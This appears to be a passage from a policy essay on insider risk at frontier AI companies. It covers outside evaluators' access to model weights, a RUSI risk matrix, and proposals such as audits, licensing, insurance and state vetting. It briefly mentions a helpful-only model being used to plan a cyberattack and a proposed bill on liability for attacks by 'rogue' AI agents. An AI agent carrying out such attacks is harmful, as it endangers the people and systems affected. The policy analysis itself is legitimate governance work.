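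An employee who speaks to an outside evaluator takes a bigger risk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information.

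The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both sides could be partly right. A company that wants to protect its secrets has to enforce its rules on everyone, including people with good motives. Outsiders also don't know what the researchers disclosed. But an evaluator needs staff to explain what the records mean, and employees will say as little as possible if they can't tell which answers might get them fired. OpenAI also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 after he shared a document with outside researchers, which gives its staff another reason to be careful.

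The law gives little protection to employees who talk to an outside evaluator such as METR. California's new protection covers some employees who go to their managers or the authorities, but it doesn't extend to talking to METR. A company could reduce the problem by giving staff written permission to answer an evaluator's questions, with a short list of exceptions that the evaluator may publish.

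### Every evaluator is another insider

An outside evaluator who has an account, a laptop and a desk at a company fits the definition of an insider. Some evaluators work for several companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for example, describes its assessments of the internal use of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that such evaluators could unintentionally carry know-how from one company to another. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack.

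They still favour more access, because evaluators with too little can miss dangerous abilities. Two outside teams had less than a week to test one Anthropic model in 2025. The practical problem is deciding which access a particular check needs.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has published a guide called *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). It drew on 39 experts, including some from AI companies, and had financial support from Google. The guide includes a matrix that rates how much each kind of access adds to each kind of risk. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" that the access makes the attack noticeably easier, and "low" that it contributes little. The table shows part of the matrix.

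| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Theft of know-how | Tampering | Accidental leak | Access that outlasts the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send requests and read answers | Medium | Low | Not rated | Low | Medium |
| Read the model's internals | High | Medium | Not rated | High | Not rated |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium | High |
| See training data | Not rated | High | Medium | High | Not rated |
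| See test results | Not rated | Medium | Low | High | Not rated |
| Use the machines that run the model | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Every kind of access carries some risk, and the ability to change a model is the most dangerous overall. The ratings are the experts' judgement, and Hurel and colleagues call them "merely indicative". The low risk rating for sending requests also depends on the model. Outsiders used Mythos Preview with only the ability to send it requests.

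The matrix covers people who evaluate models. Someone who checks insider controls needs different things, such as the list of people with access, the logs and the records of staff vetting. None of these requires reading the weights. Even a simulated theft could use a worthless file the same size as the weights. But the auditor would still learn where the company's defences are weak, and a thief would pay well for that information.

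This also suggests a limit on evaluators' access. If four organisations each sent six people with permission to copy the weights, those 24 evaluators alone would exceed RAND's SL3 limit of 20.

Most of the proposed safeguards are ordinary insider controls. Hurel and colleagues want evaluators to use hardware keys and accounts that expire automatically, and to work in environments from which they cannot export data. The company would screen evaluators and check their organisation's security before letting them in, then record their sessions. Charnock and colleagues add escorts and on-site document rooms, both of which other industries already use.

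Some of these safeguards also weaken the check. An escort who is there to prevent leaks can see which records interest the evaluator and may make employees less willing to talk. One solution is to record everything the evaluators do but keep the recordings from the team they are examining unless there is a sign of theft.

### Proposals for stronger checks

Five proposals would make companies rely less on their own judgement. They deal with different failures, so the choice between them depends partly on which insider seems most dangerous.

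| Proposal | Would mainly catch | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory audits | Controls that exist only on paper; permissions that nobody removed | A quick theft between audits |
| A licence tied to a security level | A company that builds a dangerous model behind weak defences | Misuse by staff with proper access |
| Confidential reports to government | A sudden rise in the number of people with access | Anything the company overlooks or leaves out |
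| Compulsory insurance | Security that is plainly worse than at rival companies | Thefts that nobody discovers |
| State help with vetting and counter-intelligence | Planted candidates; staff working for a foreign service | Careless staff; executives who bend the rules |

Blumenthal has proposed mandatory independent audits in his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of serious incidents (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Anthropic also says in its policy that outside bodies should ideally decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. A requirement to cooperate would have made a difference in the summer of 2026, when Altman declined to appear at a Senate hearing on the breach, according to its chairman, Josh Hawley (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing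 Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

The main objection to outside audits is that auditors who depend on the companies for work will go easy on them, as may have happened with audits of payment card security. Supporters can answer that a regulator should choose the auditor and require a simulated theft as part of the audit. This would address the auditors' financial dependence but not the shortage of qualified people, many of whom know each other. A federal audit law could also override state laws. A leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted it was better than no bill.

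Licensing is stricter because a company would have to show that it could protect certain models before building or using them, whereas a fine comes only after something has gone wrong. Altman suggested a licensing agency to the Senate in 2023, and Blumenthal and Hawley proposed one later that year. A licence could require SL4 for the models where Anthropic already recommends it.

Opponents say that licences protect large companies from new competitors and let officials decide how fast research may go. Supporters could reply that the requirement need apply only to the few companies with the most capable models, and that it could specify the kind of attacker a company must withstand without prescribing the controls. The harder problem is that there is no agreed test to show that a company has reached SL4, so licensing would need good audits first.

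Confidential reporting would be the easiest to introduce, since California already receives summaries of some internal risks. Helen Toner wants companies to tell the government more, as do Delaney and colleagues. One objection is that a collection of such reports would be an obvious target for spies. The government could reduce that danger by collecting headcounts and test results but leaving detection rules and network plans with the companies. The figures would still come from the companies, so the government would need the power to check some of them.

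Private insurers would have a reason to inspect the security of the AI companies they cover. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that expected to pay for a theft could send in its own testers and charge more to a company that let hundreds of people copy its model weights.

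Anthropic warns that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe. Weil's answer is to make companies pay extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have become disasters, which would raise premiums before a disaster happened. But insurers have almost no record of stolen weights to base prices on, and insurance matters only if the company is liable. Hawley is planning a bill to make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, which puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). A bill about agents might not cover a person who steals a model and uses it elsewhere.

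RAND, the SL5 Task Force and the presidential memorandum of June 2026 support state help with vetting and counter-intelligence. Of the five, only state help would give a company information it cannot get for itself, such as a warning that a foreign service has approached one of its engineers. It would help most against the state-backed insiders whom companies have the least commercial reason to stop.

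The main objection to government vetting is that it would affect foreign staff most and would let the government influence whom a private company employs. Restricting the deepest checks to the few people responsible for the model weights, as the SL5 draft does, would spare most employees from them. Those who failed a check would also need a way to appeal, but appeals are difficult when the evidence is secret.
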